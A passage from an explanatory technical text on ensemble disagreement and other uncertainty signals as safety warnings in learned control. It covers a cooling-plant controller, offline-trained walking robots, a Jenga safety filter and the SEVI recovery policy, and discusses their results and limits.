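The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its records. Networks trained on these records often predicted them well from the weather and other conditions alone, without using the settings.

Disagreement gives no useful warning when every network ignores a setting. Each network makes the same prediction whatever the setting's value, so the spread doesn't change either. The engineers found this problem by running tests based on their knowledge of cooling. For example, the records showed that two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low and less when it is high. The engineers changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction, but in early versions it didn't move at all.

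They fixed this partly by choosing the networks' inputs by hand, sometimes accepting a higher average prediction error to get the effects of the settings right. They also stopped training on the old controller's records, although these were about ten times as plentiful as the new system's own. This result is discouraging for offline learning, which would have to rely on records of that kind.

The system was only partly an offline learner, because it retrained every day on the data it had gathered so far, including the results of its experiments. If it overestimated how well a setting would work and tried it, the poor result was in the training data before its next turn.

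No test isolated the ensemble's contribution. Luo and colleagues explain that weather, demand and equipment changed too much for them to compare versions of the system in the time they had. Some of the savings have explanations unrelated to disagreement. The system often ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, and it learned to compensate for badly calibrated temperature sensors, but a single network might have learned to do both.

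### Walking robots trained from records

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies without any new data and then ran them on the four-legged robot ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. They believe they are the first to use an offline method with this kind of penalty for full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

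Their dynamics model has one shared network with five output heads that each predict the next sensor readings. The policy trains on simulated runs of 100 steps, and its reward at each step is the predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the heads' predictions. The penalty is the same kind discussed earlier for dynamics models, but the runs are much longer than the five steps of the original method.

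Whether the robots could walk depended on the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.2$ they were unstable and collided with things, although the dynamics model had predicted high rewards. With $\lambda=2$ they stood still or made small, useless movements. With $\lambda=1$ they walked well. This is better evidence than the cooling study, because only the penalty changed. But the usable range may be narrow, and an engineer who couldn't test on the robot or in an accurate simulator would have trouble finding it.

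Li and colleagues also plotted disagreement against prediction error for the four-legged robot, and the two rose together over a simulated run. This is weaker support than it looks, because both tend to grow with every step the model predicts. They could rise together even if disagreement couldn't distinguish an accurate run from an inaccurate one of the same length.

The next table gives scores on the real ANYmal D. All the offline policies trained on a million recorded steps.

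| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Offline, all steps simulated | 0.82 |
| Offline, 20% real steps | 0.91 |
| Offline, 40% real steps | 0.78 |
| Offline, 60% real steps | 0.59 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 |
| Trial and error in a carefully tuned simulator | 0.88 |

Some real data helped, but too much made the policy worse and caused more failures. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the real data, which came from a competent policy and contained few risky movements. The penalty evidently did not make up for the lack of failures in that data.

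A robot can succeed more easily when it can keep collecting data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one-wheeled robot that learned to race. Its policy trained on runs simulated by an ensemble of dynamics models, and each run ended when the models' predictions became too uncertain. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot clearly beat a conventional controller, but the system had repeatedly gathered new data and retrained, so this was not offline learning.

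### A filter for a block tower

The clearest live test of disagreement used a robot arm playing Jenga, which has to pull a block from a tower without toppling it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a dynamics model on 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which had failed. A separate ensemble of five networks predicts the dynamics model's next internal state, and the system treats high disagreement among the networks as a failure, just as it treats a fallen tower.

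The system also looks ahead. Let $m(s)$ be a margin that is negative in a failed or highly uncertain situation. Apart from a discount factor, the safety score is

$$V(s)=\min\{m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\},$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$. This is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. The system lets an action go ahead if the score of the predicted next situation is high enough, and otherwise a fallback policy acts. In the video game with lava, warnings often came after the fatal jump. Here the score should fall before the point of no return, if the model predicts well enough.

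Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold using 30 recorded attempts held out of training. For each attempt, they found the disagreement level that 90% of its steps stayed below, and they used the 28th smallest of these levels as the threshold. Like the alarms set from successful runs alone, this threshold limits only false alarms.

They then replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with the full filter and in 82% with a filter that ignored disagreement, a difference far too large to be chance. The filter that ignored disagreement had a stricter threshold for the safety score, which should have helped it. But the full filter intervened more than twice as often, and the replays didn't test whether the arm could still finish the game.

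Both were measured in a simulated task of pulling out the middle one of three blocks. The last two filters in the table use the same kind of ensemble but summarise its disagreement differently.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and variance of mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and entropy-based disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

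The entropy-based measure subtracts the members' average predicted randomness from the randomness of their combined prediction. It stopped about as many failures as the plain variance and let the arm finish far more often. In the earlier tests of dynamics models, simple standard deviations did better than more elaborate measures, so an engineer can't assume that one measure suits every system.

Disagreement was most useful when the records contained few failures. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 safe drives and 50 random ones, including disagreement raised the safety score's accuracy from 84% to 93%. With 1,000 random drives, the accuracy was 97% with or without disagreement.

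Seo and colleagues added a rule that halts the robot if disagreement is too high even for the fallback policy's action. A person then has to help. In demonstrations, the robot carried on when a block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different. But they warn that the model can also be wrong about familiar situations, where the ensemble members may well agree.

### A recovery policy with a different warning

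In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a warning signal other than ensemble disagreement. A robot arm learned by trial and error to plug in a USB connector. Before each movement, a safety critic estimated the risk of a future accident and the uncertainty of that estimate. If either was too high, control passed to a recovery policy trained offline on 200 demonstrations in which people steered the arm away from trouble.

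The critic outputs a mean risk and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its uncertainty is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The part $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ is the expected noise variance, and $\nu$ acts like a number of observations. With a noise variance of 2, the uncertainty is 2 if $\nu=1$ and 0.2 if $\nu=10$. But the network predicts $\nu$ instead of counting observations, so for an unsupported action $\nu$ is an extrapolation too. Still, Shithil and Liu found that the uncertainty fell as they trained the critic on more data from the same region.

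Each rule below had three training sessions of three hours on the real robot.

| When the recovery policy takes over | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 56 |
| High risk, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| High risk, SEVI's critic | 66% | 32 |
| High risk or high uncertainty, SEVI's critic | 83% | 15 |

The last two rows use the same critic and recovery policy, so comparing them isolates the value of the uncertainty estimate quite well. But at the same risk threshold, a rule with two triggers flags more actions than a rule with one, and a stricter risk threshold alone might have prevented some of the same accidents.

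Shithil and Liu compared an ensemble's predictions on the USB task with SEVI's, both under familiar conditions and after adding distracting objects and moving cables. They did not let the ensemble control the recovery policy.

| Measure | Ensemble, familiar | SEVI, familiar | Ensemble, changed | SEVI, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe runs | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
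| AUC of the uncertainty estimate | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The ensemble was nearly as good as SEVI at separating the cases it should flag from the others, but its calibration was much worse. Calibration matters less for an alarm than for a penalty. The ensemble took 8.2 milliseconds per prediction, and SEVI took 2.6. Shithil and Liu present speed as a major advantage, but this robot acts only ten times a second, so either would be fast enough.

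### The outcomes of blocked actions

When a live system blocks the actions it flags as unreliable, nobody sees what those actions would have done. If a filter blocks 100 movements and the robot has no accidents, the filter may have prevented anywhere from zero to 100 accidents.

The cooling system's experiments could partly solve this problem. In them, the system favoured settings with uncertain energy use, and the plant's actual consumption was known 15 minutes later. Comparing the spread with the prediction error in those records would test the energy warning directly, but Luo and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The warnings about temperature and other limits can't be tested in the same way, because the system never ran the settings that its filter discarded.

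Seo and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying actions that had already toppled the tower. These replays show how many failures the filter prevents, but measuring its false alarm rate would require replaying successful attempts too. Where a failure does as little harm as a fallen tower, engineers could also let a random sample of blocked actions go ahead and count how many fail.
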